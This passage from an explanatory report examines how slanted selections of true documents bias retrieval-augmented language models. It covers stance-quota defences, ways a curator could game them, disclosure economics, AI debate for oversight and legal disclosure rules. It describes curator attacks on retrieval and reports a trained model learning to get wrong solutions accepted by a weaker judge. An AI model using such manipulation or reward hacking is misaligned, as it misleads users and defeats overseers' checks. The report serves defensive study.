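| 11.9% | +0.230 / −0.197 | +0.086 / +0.024 | +0.014 / −0.024 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 / −0.234 | +0.053 / +0.048 | −0.005 / −0.034 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 / −0.325 | +0.153 / +0.038 | +0.024 / +0.019 |

The complete defence moved the scores 0.106 to 0.350 closer to zero. The reductions were statistically significant at the three larger shares but not at the smallest, where there was less slant to remove.

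Most of the improvement came from the quota. At the two largest shares, the quota alone reduced the slant by 0.186 to 0.287, while the instruction alone reduced it by 0.019 to 0.130. This fits Usman's finding that a warning about slanted selection barely changed models' decisions.

The researchers also tested four other models at the largest share. The table shows their scores before and after the complete defence.

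| Model | Supporting passages added | Opposing passages added |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 → +0.063 | −0.424 → −0.034 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 → +0.045 | −0.095 → +0.019 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 → +0.053 | −0.353 → −0.005 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 → +0.058 | −0.314 → +0.043 |

With supporting passages added, the four models still had small positive scores of 0.045 to 0.063, three of them statistically distinguishable from zero. Claude scored +0.043 without an attack, so these remaining scores may not be due to the attack. The researchers suggest that the models' own opinions, the judge's labels or differences in the passages' style could explain them. Scores for these four models without any added passages would help separate the possibilities.

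A score near zero can also mean either that supporting and opposing answers balance out or that every answer is neutral. After the defence, the confidence interval for Gemma's score with supporting passages added ran only from 0.010 to 0.082, which suggests that most of its answers had become neutral. Users may want neutral answers on a disputed policy, but making answers neutral is a bigger change than removing an attacker's influence.

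The defence didn't seem to make answers worse when there was no attack. GPT-5.4 rated their coverage of the relevant arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the defence and 4.0 without it, while its ratings for accuracy and support from sources hardly changed. Two people also rated a sample of the answers and, on average, preferred those produced with the defence in each category.

The defence needs no extra calls to the large model, and it adds little delay if the system has a graphics processor. Labelling 20 passages took about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, or 1.5% of the 5.9 seconds that Claude typically took to answer. On an ordinary processor it took about 0.95 seconds, or 16%. Labelling all 50 passages took 0.34 seconds on the graphics processor and 3.8 seconds on the ordinary one.

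### Why different passages aren't enough

The researchers compared the quota, without the instruction, with maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a diversity method that avoids passages similar to those already chosen. They ran this comparison with the largest share of added passages.

| Method | Score, supporting / opposing added | Attacker's passages among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Five closest passages | +0.373 / −0.325 | 1.74 / 1.42 |
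| Random five from the top 20 | +0.330 / −0.234 | 1.27 / 1.15 |
| MMR | +0.197 / −0.148 | 1.05 / 0.90 |
| Quota alone | +0.153 / +0.038 | 1.18 / 0.99 |

MMR let through fewer of the attacker's passages than the quota did, but left a clearly larger slant when those passages opposed the claim. When they supported it, the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance. A varied set of passages can still be one-sided, because passages with different words and arguments can favor the same side.

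The quota doesn't check whether two passages on the same side rest on different evidence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrases of one argument outweighed distinct arguments. A quota limits this repetition because a curator who adds twelve restatements of a study can fill only that side's two places. But both places may go to the same study. Applying a diversity method within each side might prevent this, although *Factual Yet One-Sided* didn't test that combination.

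### When the evidence favours one side

A stance score near zero is a sensible target only if no answer is correct. In the drug example, 8 studies favoured the claim and 12 opposed it, which put its probability at about 16%. Under the quota, the reader sees two studies on each side. These cancel out, so a reader who started at 50% stays there.

The table compares this result with those from other ways of reading the evidence, using the same assumptions about the studies. The third column shows what a reader would conclude from the most likely mix in a random draw of five.

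| Studies for / against | All 20 studies | Most likely random five | Two for, two against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 18 | 0.2% | 12% | 50% |
| 8 / 12 | 16% | 40% | 50% |
| 18 / 2 | 99.8% | 88% | 50% |

The quota produces the same answer in every row. This does little harm when the evidence is nearly even, because a random sample of five studies wouldn't reveal much either. But when 18 of the 20 studies agree, the quota removes nearly all the information the reader needs.

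A fixed quota can still be better than a record that a curator controls. If a curator showed a naive reader only five favourable studies from the pool of 8 favourable and 12 unfavourable, the reader would reach 88%, which is 72 percentage points too high. The quota reduces that error to 34 points. Whether it helps overall depends on how often curators slant the record and how often the full evidence is lopsided.

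Telling the model that the two passages on each side were chosen from 8 favourable and 12 opposing studies would restore the missing information, but the system would need a reliable count of independent studies.

Journalists have long had a similar problem with false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. The paper notes that interest groups can exploit journalists' wish to be fair in order to spread doubt and delay political action.

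Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, measured what happens when a model reads documents on both sides of a question with an established answer. They used health questions, such as whether the drug Dupixent can treat eczema. Their harmful documents contradicted the medical consensus, so the study concerns false documents, not selected true ones. The table gives GPT-4.1's results for 27 general health questions, worded to lean towards the right answer. For these results, a language model wrote the false documents from scratch to support the wrong answer, which was the most damaging of the methods tested.

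| What the model read | Answers that matched the consensus |
|---|---|
| No documents | 92.5% |
| One helpful document | 97.4% |
| One false document | 1.7% |
| One of each, helpful first | 39.1% |
| One of each, false first | 45.0% |
| Eight false passages, two helpful | 4% |
| Eight helpful passages, two false | 100% |

Adding one helpful document restored much of the accuracy lost to the false one, but the model still did far worse with one document on each side than with no documents. Some of the answers not counted as correct may have been undecided rather than wrong, since the measure counted only answers that took the correct side. That would still be a poor result for a question the model could usually answer from memory.

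The results might differ for true documents that favour the wrong side. Such documents can't state the false conclusion as a fact, which could make them less persuasive. But they also give a model that can already answer correctly no false statement to reject.

Weighting documents by reliability could make a quota less crude, but it isn't an easy fix. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, treats all documents equally, as a quota does, and can't distinguish a dispute between credible sources from one created by a poor source. In a small test, its researchers had a model judge the documents' trustworthiness before revising its answers. This raised one model's score on questions about common misconceptions only from 85.03 to 85.19.

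### Missing sides and wrong labels

The quota can select only from what the retriever finds. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, the system couldn't fill the quota in 10 of the 420 combinations of a question and an altered collection at the largest share. In all 10, the missing passage was the neutral one. One question was whether it is wise to sell birth control without a prescription. Of the top 20 passages, 11 were in favour and 9 were against, and the classifier found no neutral passage even in the top 50. The system therefore added a third supporting passage, and the answer supported such sales.

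A missing opposing side would be more serious, but these collections could hardly test for that because ProCon publishes arguments on both sides. Other collections are less complete. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) found that the best combination of retriever and collection covered every perspective within the top 100 documents for only 83.1% of questions. Successful searches needed 17.8 documents on average.

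If one side is missing, the rule fills that side's places with documents from the other, and the model receives a one-sided record. The system could instead leave the places empty and report which side it couldn't find. A quota doesn't help if a curator supplies the whole folder and leaves out the opposing documents.

Wrong labels can cause the same failure even when both sides are present. The classifier labelled about 90% of the attacker's passages correctly, but in 113 of the 420 combinations at least one of the five selected passages had the wrong label. For example, when the question was whether people prefer digital voting methods, two of the attacker's passages supported electronic voting machines by criticising online voting. The classifier labelled them as opposing, so the system chose four supporting passages, all from the attacker, and no opposing ones.

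Across all questions, the effect of wrong labels was harder to see. The researchers compared questions with and without a wrong label in six settings and found a clear difference in only one, where answers to mislabelled questions leaned 0.24 further towards the attacker's side. These errors were accidental, and the study didn't test an attacker who deliberately writes supporting passages as criticism of an alternative so that the classifier puts them on the wrong side.

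The voting case also shows that a question may have more than two sides. Someone can prefer paper ballots, voting machines or online voting, and a passage against one of these doesn't necessarily support either of the others. Even with only two sides, which documents belong to each depends on how the question is worded. A study that finds a new drug works better than a placebo but worse than an older drug might support the claim that the new drug works and oppose the claim that doctors should prefer it to the older one. Anyone who controls the wording, including a program that rewrites the user's question, therefore has some control over which documents count toward each side's quota. *Factual Yet One-Sided* used ready-made controversies and didn't compare different ways of dividing them.

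### A curator who plans for the quota

Under ordinary retrieval, a curator's passage has to rank among the five closest to reach the model. Under the quota, it can rank much lower if few other passages support the same conclusion. Suppose the honest documents on a question all reach one conclusion, and a curator adds two accurate passages for the opposite one. Both enter the record if they rank in the top 50 and the classifier labels them correctly. The model then sees two passages on each side, so the quota, which was meant to limit the curator's influence, gives the curator's side half of the record. *Factual Yet One-Sided* didn't test this attack, since every topic already had arguments on both sides.

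A curator could also supply weak passages for the opposing side. The rule takes the two opposing passages that best match the question, regardless of how good their arguments are. If the curator adds two weak objections that closely match the question, they can displace stronger ones. The record would still meet the quota, and every passage could be accurate. The study didn't test this either, and related experiments give only a rough idea of how well it would work.

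In *What Counts as Evidence?*, changing the quality of the evidence moved most models' choices by only 1 to 15 percentage points. The poorer version lacked part of the text that identified a report's subject. If models discount weak arguments just as little, the feeble objections would keep most of their force, and the curator would gain little by choosing them. But a weak passage added to create false balance would also keep most of its force.

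Other experiments suggest that content matters more than this. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, gave five models three to seven short arguments for one side of each of 30 disputed questions, after checking the arguments for false information. The arguments often shifted the models' answers, but using more of them didn't consistently work better. Arguments about other questions were less effective. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, reports that an argument's strength affected how often models moved towards it, but gives little data on the size of the effect.

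These experiments didn't set strong arguments against weak ones, so they don't measure how much a curator would gain by doing so. They do suggest that the two sides can have unequal influence even when each gets two passages. An alternative to equal numbers of passages is to give each side an equal opportunity to choose its evidence, since a party that wants to win has a reason to leave out its weakest arguments.

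## Two advocates who select opposite evidence

The seller in the drug example misled the reader by showing five favourable studies and leaving out the twelve unfavourable ones. Suppose a rival company can read the same 20 studies and wants the reader to reject the drug. If all 20 studies fit, the seller shows the eight favourable ones and the rival shows the twelve unfavourable ones. Even a naive reader then reaches the right answer, 16%, although neither company tried to give a balanced picture. But if each company may show only five studies, the two sets cancel out and the reader stays at 50%, as under the stance quota.

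A second curator can therefore undo the first one's selection completely, partly or not at all. Economists have identified some conditions under which the second curator succeeds even when the reader is naive. In experiments where AI advocates argued before judges who couldn't read the source, human judges usually did better with two opposed advocates than with a single adviser. The results for AI judges are more mixed.

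### When competition can replace scepticism

Milgrom, one of the economists behind the unraveling result, and John Roberts later asked whether competition between rivals who can prove what they say will bring out all the relevant information (*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, 1985). They found that a sophisticated, well-informed reader may not need the competition, and that it generally isn't enough for an unsophisticated or badly informed one. It can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the reader then has less to know and work out. Gentzkow and Kamenica, who devised the prosecutor example, say that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

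Suppose a claimant has lost $5 million, and both sides hold documents that prove it. The defendant gains by producing them if the court is leaning towards $7 million, and the claimant gains if it is leaning towards $3 million. Whenever the court's estimate is wrong, one side has a reason to produce the documents. Unlike the reader in Dye's model, the court therefore doesn't have to estimate the chance that a silent party holds evidence.

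*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, an additional party can leave the reader worse off. Each party expects the other's evidence to correct part of any false impression, so it gains less by disclosing its own. If concealment is costly instead, the effect reverses and one party's disclosure encourages the other's.

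The damages example also depends on documents that settle the question. When the evidence consists of many inconclusive studies, the outcome depends on how many each side shows and how the reader combines them.

### A jury that takes the evidence at face value

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that is naive and starts with a bias. Litigants pay to produce statistical evidence and then choose which of it to present. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

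A simple contest, which ignores chance, shows how this is possible. Two parties are dividing $1,000. In a large archive, 20% of the documents support the claimant and 80% support the defendant, so a jury that saw them all would award the claimant 20% of the money. Pulling a document from the archive costs $1. Each party shows the jury only the documents that help it, and the claimant's share of the money equals the share of displayed documents that support the claim.

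Only one document in five helps the claimant, so each useful one costs the claimant $5 on average. Each useful one costs the defendant $1.25. If the claimant shows h documents and the defendant shows t, one more document is worth about

1,000 × t / (h + t)² dollars to the claimant, and
1,000 × h / (h + t)² dollars to the defendant.

Both sides search until the next useful document is worth only what it costs to find. The first expression then equals 5 and the second 1.25, so t is four times h. The claimant shows 32 documents, the defendant shows 128, and the jury awards 20%. Each side has pulled 160 documents, so the difference in how many they show comes from the contents of the archive.

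In the same way, the jury's initial bias doesn't affect the award as long as both sides produce documents. If the jury starts as though it had already seen 20 documents for the claimant, the claimant finds only 12 more and the award is still 20%. But if it starts as though it had seen 50, the claimant has no reason to search, the defendant stops at 150 documents, and the award is 25%.

It also depends on equal costs. If the defendant could search at half the claimant's price, the award would fall to 11%.

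### Equal exposure instead of equal display

In many disputes the evidence already exists, and nobody can force its owners to release it. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, ask what a platform can still do by controlling how prominently it displays each side's evidence. In their model, two advocates own separate pools of true observations, and one wants the reader's estimate to be high while the other wants it low. The reader naively averages the displayed evidence together with a fixed benchmark, whose weight becomes negligible when the pools are large.

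In the main example, an observation equals 9 with probability 1/5 and 4 with probability 4/5, so the true average is 5. The upward advocate wants to show nines and the downward advocate wants to show fours. If the platform displays equal numbers of each, the reader's estimate is (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5.

Cao and Sun propose a different kind of equality. Before anyone knows the results, the platform assigns every observation its own amount of exposure, with the same total for each side. If an advocate withholds an observation, its exposure expires. With 100 observations on each side, the upward advocate shows about 20 nines and leaves 80 places empty, while the downward advocate shows about 80 fours and leaves 20 empty. The average of the display is

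(20 × 9 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 5

The advocates had equal opportunities to show evidence, but one showed four times as much because four times as much evidence supported its position.

The advocates don't have to know that 5 is the right answer. An observation raises the average if it is above the current average and lowers it if it is below, so each advocate decides what to show by comparing it with the estimate they jointly produce. At an estimate c, the upward and downward pulls balance when

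1/2 × 1/5 × (9 − c) = 1/2 × 4/5 × (c − 4)

which gives c = 5. Cao and Sun proved that every finite set of observations has exactly one equilibrium estimate, which also serves as the cutoff for both advocates. When both pools come from the same distribution and are large, equal exposure brings this estimate to the true mean, however lopsided the distribution is. The reason is that the average distance above a mean, counting everything below it as zero, always equals the average distance below it.

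### Why unused exposure has to expire

If advocates can transfer a withheld item's exposure to the items they still show, the upward advocate's nines receive that side's whole share, and the fours receive the other side's. The reader's estimate then returns to 6.5. A favourable result no longer has little influence just because it is rare.

The loss is greater than it appears from one wrong answer. The table adds a second case, in which nines are common and the true average is 8.

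| Rule | Nines are 1/5 of the evidence | Nines are 4/5 of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everything shown | 5 | 8 |
| Equal numbers of nines and fours | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Equal exposure, unused part expires | 5 | 8 |
| Equal exposure, unused part moves | 6.5 | 6.5 |

When exposure can move, the estimate is the same in both cases, so it carries no information about which case is true. Cao and Sun proved this more generally for large pools with a fixed range of possible values. Each advocate shows its most extreme observations, and the estimate depends only on the ends of the range and how the platform divides the exposure.

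A partial transfer distorts the estimate less than a full one. By their formula, letting advocates reassign a quarter of their unused exposure moves the estimate in the first case from 5 to 5.6. When observations can take a continuous range of values, a partial transfer also makes advocates more selective. The upward advocate starts to withhold observations that are only slightly above the current estimate, because their exposure raises the estimate more when given to higher observations. The platform could correct for this by changing the split between the sides, but the right correction depends on how common favourable evidence is, which the platform doesn't know in advance.

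Equal exposure can also fail when the two pools differ. Suppose the upward advocate's observations are 0 or 10 and the downward advocate's are 4 or 6, all equally likely within their pools. Both pools average 5. With 100 items each, the upward advocate shows 50 tens and the downward advocate shows everything, since even the sixes lower the overall average, which comes to 6.7. The side with more widely scattered evidence has more extreme items, so it should get less exposure, which in this example is one sixth of the total. If the platform can't tell beforehand which side's evidence is more scattered, it has to compromise and accept some error.

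Even when the estimate is right on average, it is less precise than one based on all the evidence. Cao and Sun calculate that selection raises the estimate's variance by 25% in large pools of observations spread evenly between 0 and 1.

### Dividing a context window

The obvious way to divide a context window between two advocates is to give each the same number of words and let it choose what to include. Each advocate can then shift its space to the documents that help it most. An advocate with two good documents out of a hundred could fill its half with those two, and a naive reader would think the sides were evenly matched.

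A closer equivalent of Cao and Sun's rule would start with a list of eligible documents, drawn up before the advocates know what is in them. Each document would get an allowance of perhaps 200 words. An advocate could release or withhold a document, but couldn't use a withheld document's allowance for another. With ten documents per side, drawn from a pool like the one in the example, the upward advocate would release about two and the downward advocate about eight, leaving half of the total space empty.

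Ordinary retrieval breaks this rule, because when a filter removes one passage, the next-ranked one takes its place. A system that followed the rule would have to leave that place empty and return fewer passages. Cao and Sun also looked at filling empty places with neutral content, and found that this pulls the estimate towards whatever value the neutral content suggests.

The list is difficult to compile because each entry has to correspond to one independent piece of evidence. Otherwise, a curator could enter one study twelve times in different words, and it would get twelve allowances. Trial registries could supply such a list, but few other fields have registries. Ten documents per side is also a small sample, so one advocate could easily get twice its usual number of favourable documents by chance.

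Nobody seems to have tested this rule on a language model. The model might not average what it reads, and two striking documents could outweigh eight dull ones. Still, the calculation is a reason to be wary of equal word limits when the answer depends on how much evidence each side has.

### Judges who see only verified quotations

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. The researchers hoped that lies and omissions would be easier to expose than to defend. In early experiments, short debates between people didn't make judges significantly more accurate.

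In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results in a setting close to curation. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Two copies of a model had the full story, and each argued for one of two answers over three rounds. The judge saw the arguments but never the story. A tool checked each quotation against the text and marked exact matches as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those.

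For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, a format called consultancy. The adviser had the story and the quotation tool, argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and took questions. Both formats allowed at most 900 words from the advocates.

| What the judge had | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
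| Two opposed advocates | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | at least 89% | 92.5% |

People with two advocates did nearly as well as people who could read the story. The figure for those who could read it comes from an earlier study and is probably too low for these questions.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This made the AI judge more accurate in debates but less accurate when it heard from a single adviser, because the added persuasiveness helped single advisers most when they were wrong.

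When people had a single adviser, their most common error was failing to get the important quotations out of an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found the same problem, with many judges making errors because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, people usually made mistakes because the advocate with the right answer argued weakly, often because it had chosen poor quotations.

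The advocates could still say false things in their own words, so the experiment didn't test selection alone. In a variation with an AI judge, accuracy was highest when the advocates could only quote and lowest when they could only argue. Advocates for the wrong answer therefore gained more from commentary than from choosing among true passages. But every question had a clear answer somewhere in the story, and one good quotation could often prove it. For the same reason, the equal word limits, which advocates could use on any passage, did little harm. The drug example has no decisive passage to quote, so the experiment doesn't show how two advocates would fare there.

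*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine kinds of task, using only AI judges. Judges were more accurate with two advocates than with a single adviser assigned to a side at random. In the three tasks where only the advocates could read the article, all but the weakest judge also did better with a debate than with no help. When the judge could see everything the advocates saw, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone.

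Every judge did best when it read the article itself, which limits the case for using advocates. If the documents fit in the context window, a system should therefore show them to the model directly instead of having advocates quote from them.

The adviser is also easy for debate to beat when it is wrong half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its own answer, it chose correctly 88% of the time in the tasks with hidden articles, and judges were then more accurate with the adviser than with a debate. But judges believed the adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, and they noticed wrong answers far more often when an opponent challenged those answers. An opponent is therefore most useful when there is reason to distrust the adviser, as there is with a curator who has a stake in the answer.

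### People and AI judges in later experiments

All of those models are now old, and the stories were an artificial test. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 that people already had opinions on. GPT-4o advocates were given reference sources to cite, and 68 people judged claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptical.

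*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advocates, and there was no hidden source or quotation tool. The table shows people's accuracy before and after they read the arguments. For Khan and colleagues, the "before" figure comes from judges who saw only the question.

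| Study | Two advocates | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In all three studies, people ended up more accurate with two advocates. The gains were smaller in the later studies, where advocates had no tool to verify their quotations, but the questions and judges also differed. In the last study, the people who read debates started ten points less accurate than those with an adviser, so they had more errors to correct. After reading the debates, they were still only 57.6% accurate, which is not far above guessing.

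The averages for a single adviser hide most of what matters about a curator. The session counts in Rahman and colleagues' paper make it possible to separate advisers who argued for the truth from those who argued against it:

| What the person had | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
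| Two opposed advocates | 63% | 70% |

People who heard only an adviser with the wrong answer were much less accurate than people who had no help. About half of those who started out right changed their minds when such an adviser disagreed with them. Adding an opponent prevented most of this harm, but it lost some accuracy in cases where the adviser was right. A person who can't tell whether their adviser is right is better off with the debate.

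Results for AI judges vary with the model. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Both models were far more accurate than the people before the debates, so they had fewer errors to correct. Combining several AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy, whereas a weighted vote among people raised theirs from 45.8% to 65.3%.

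One explanation is that the advocates sometimes know no more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. That condition is easier to meet when the advocates have documents the judge can't read.

Two advisers sometimes help a judge more by collaborating than by opposing each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together for a weaker AI judge, which beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Collaboration makes sense when both advisers want the right answer, but two curators with opposite interests have little reason to cooperate, and a judge who expected them to would be easier to mislead.

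### An opponent who is too weak

In these experiments, the two advocates were usually copies of one model. Real opponents may differ in skill, money and time, and the verdict can then depend on which advocate is better rather than on the evidence.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much style alone can sway a judge. Two AI advocates argued over who was guilty in a detective story that the judge hadn't read. Each opened with true facts from the story that favoured its side, and neither was allowed to invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to be longer, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or rely on information the judge had already seen. They left the story's facts and the opponent's speeches unchanged.

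Among 369 people, the style changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This happened whether that side was right or wrong. The study was too small to show which of the four styles worked. It used only four stories, and the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an ordinary change of style would probably have a smaller effect.

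Training can create a much larger gap. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded one model for convincing a weaker judge that its solutions to maths problems were right, and for criticising those solutions in the role of an opponent. Without a word limit, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every case, whether it was right or wrong. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this. The judge then stayed accurate during training, whereas without a critic the model learned to get wrong solutions accepted. These maths problems involved no hidden documents, but a judge that favours longer submissions would be just as vulnerable to an advocate who submits a large number of genuine documents.

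Two copies of the same model may not be equally persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If a model learned a common misconception in training, the copy that has to argue against it will be the weaker advocate, and the debate will tend to confirm the error.

### An opponent with the wrong aims or the wrong files

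Two competing parties can still want to hide the same thing. Suppose two companies sell similar drugs, and each wants doctors to prefer its own. They will expose each other's failed comparisons. But if both drugs damage the liver, neither company gains by showing it, so both leave it out. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition excludes this case, because neither advocate wants the truth known. A regulator or a patients' group might want it known, so it matters who the advocates are as well as how many there are.

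A curator could also secretly control both advocates and have the opposing one present weak evidence so that it loses. The record would look adversarial, and checking the quotations would find nothing wrong. The experiments rule this out because each advocate is assigned a side and told to win, but a system that accepts outside submissions would have to find out whom each advocate works for.

An opponent can show only the evidence it has. In the experiments, both advocates had the same story or sources, while Cao and Sun assume that each side has its own pool. In the drug example, the rival had read all 20 studies. If the seller had kept most of them private and the rival had found only three of the twelve unfavourable ones, a naive reader would see eight studies against three and conclude that the drug is 88% likely to work. This is the same error as when the seller showed five studies and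 had no opponent. The rival might know that nine more studies exist, but it could only say so unless someone had the power to make the seller hand them over.

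## Legal rules for a party who controls the evidence

Under American law, a party to a lawsuit may normally present only the evidence that helps it, because courts rely on the opponent to supply the rest. Five rules cover cases where the opponent can't do so because it doesn't know a document exists, has seen only a fragment, or is absent, because the evidence is gone, or because there is no lawsuit yet. The people who wrote these rules weren't thinking of search systems, so applying them to one is an argument by analogy.

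### Evidence that helps the other side

The strictest rule applies to prosecutors. Douglas (1963) stated it for the US Supreme Court in *Brady v. Maryland*. Brady and a companion, Boblit, stood trial separately for a murder committed during a robbery. Brady admitted taking part but said that Boblit did the killing, and his lawyer asked the jury only to spare his life. Before the trial, the lawyer had asked to see Boblit's statements, and the prosecution showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing. Brady was sentenced to death and learned of the confession only after an appeal court had upheld his conviction.

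The Court held that a prosecutor who withholds favourable evidence after a request violates the accused's right to due process if the evidence is "material either to guilt or to punishment". This applies even if the prosecutor acted in good faith, because the rule is meant to prevent an unfair trial, not to punish the prosecutor. Later decisions removed the requirement of a request and extended the duty to evidence that only the police know about.

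The usual remedy is a new trial on the issue that the evidence could have affected. Brady got a new trial only on his punishment, because Maryland's highest court had found that nothing in the confession could reduce his crime below first-degree murder. Two justices dissented, partly because the state's lawyer had conceded that the confession would have been admissible on the question of guilt.

In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), the Court clarified that withheld evidence is "material" if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), it added that judges must assess the withheld items together. In the drug example, a naive reader who sees only the eight favourable studies thinks the drug is 96% likely to work. Adding any one of the twelve unfavourable studies lowers the estimate only to about 94%, so no single omission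 would change a yes-or-no verdict. Adding all twelve lowers the estimate to 16%.

The rule's main weakness is that the prosecutor applies this test first, before the trial and with an interest in the answer. If he wrongly withholds a document, the defence may never find out. The test is also hard for judges. The Maryland court wrote that it couldn't put itself in the jury's place. It had some doubt that the confession would have helped Brady at all, since the confession also described him as the one who wanted to strangle the victim.

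For a retrieval system, the closest equivalent is a log of every passage that matched the query, with its rank and any step that removed it. Such a log would make materiality easier to test than it is in court, where nobody can repeat a trial with the same jury. An auditor could run the same model many times with and without the removed passages and count how often the verdict changes. A change would show that the selection had decided the outcome, though not that the first verdict was wrong.

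The log can't cover documents that never entered the collection. The law deals with this by making the prosecutor responsible for a known set of files, including those held by the police. In a search system, no one has that responsibility for studies that a seller never uploaded.

### The rest of a statement

Suppose a defendant told the police, "The knife is mine, but I lent it to my brother in May." A prosecutor who read the jury only the first four words would be quoting accurately. Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, known as the rule of completeness, lets the defendant require the prosecutor to introduce the rest immediately if it "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time".

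Until December 2023, the party who had used the fragment could sometimes keep the rest out as hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. In a 2021 report, the federal advisory committee on evidence, which had discussed the problem for four years, found that courts disagreed (reprinted in Colorado Judicial Branch, 2025). The amended rule lets the rest in despite a hearsay objection and covers every kind of statement, including unrecorded conversations, whereas the old one covered only writings and recordings (John Marshall Law School, 2023). It keeps the existing fairness standard, according to the committee's note, reprinted in Carolina Academic Press' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023).

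The rule works only if the opponent knows what the rest of the statement contains. It also generally doesn't let the opponent add a separate document just because that document supports the other side, such as an unfavorable study when a seller has introduced five others in full.

Retrieval systems produce misleading fragments even when nobody intends it, because a study's main result and its limitations can easily end up in different passages. A completeness control would fetch the text before and after each retrieved passage, along with any correction or later version of the document.

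This rule is probably the easiest of the legal rules to copy, since a program can fetch neighbouring text without an opponent to request it. But adding one passage on each side turns five 100-word passages into 1,500 words, and much of the added text will be irrelevant because the program can't judge what fairness requires. The program also needs the whole document. If a curator supplies only an excerpt, the system can only warn the model that the rest is missing. Adding neighbouring text to the passage about Ethereum's returns in 2021 would help only if the same article went on to mention the crash.

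### When only one side appears

A judge sometimes has to decide after hearing only one side, for example when someone needs an urgent order before anyone can reach the other party. Lawyers call this an ex parte proceeding. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge then depends entirely on that side's lawyer for the facts. Lawyers can usually leave out facts that hurt their case, but the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(d), a template for the states' own rules of conduct, removes that freedom in these proceedings. In the version published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, the lawyer must disclose every material fact they know that the court needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse".

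A lawyer who breaks the rule risks professional discipline, and a court that finds out can cancel the order. But the duty covers only what the lawyer knows, so a lawyer who avoids looking for unfavorable facts has less to disclose.

The rule also applies less widely than its purpose might suggest. North Carolina State Bar's *98 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* considers a lawyer who has an unfavourable letter from a client's physician before a Social Security disability hearing, where the agency normally sends no lawyer to argue against the claim. The State Bar concluded that the lawyer didn't have to give the letter to the administrative law judge, because advocates generally need not present facts that hurt their clients.

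An administrative law judge can look into the facts, while a judge who faces an emergency application has little chance to. An AI research agent that can search elsewhere is more like the administrative law judge, and a model that reads one folder is more like the judge in the emergency hearing. The argument for a duty of candour is therefore strongest when one party supplies everything the model reads.

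Under such a duty, a sole supplier of documents would have to state its interest in the answer, how many relevant documents it holds, and which documents it knows of that count against the answer it favours. A selection-aware reader needs much the same facts. But the system has no way to punish a false answer, and an anonymous user who ticks a box risks nothing, unlike a lawyer, who can lose a licence. A company that uses a model to assess suppliers' bids could write the duty into its contracts and cancel the deal if a supplier's declaration proved false.

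### Evidence that no longer exists

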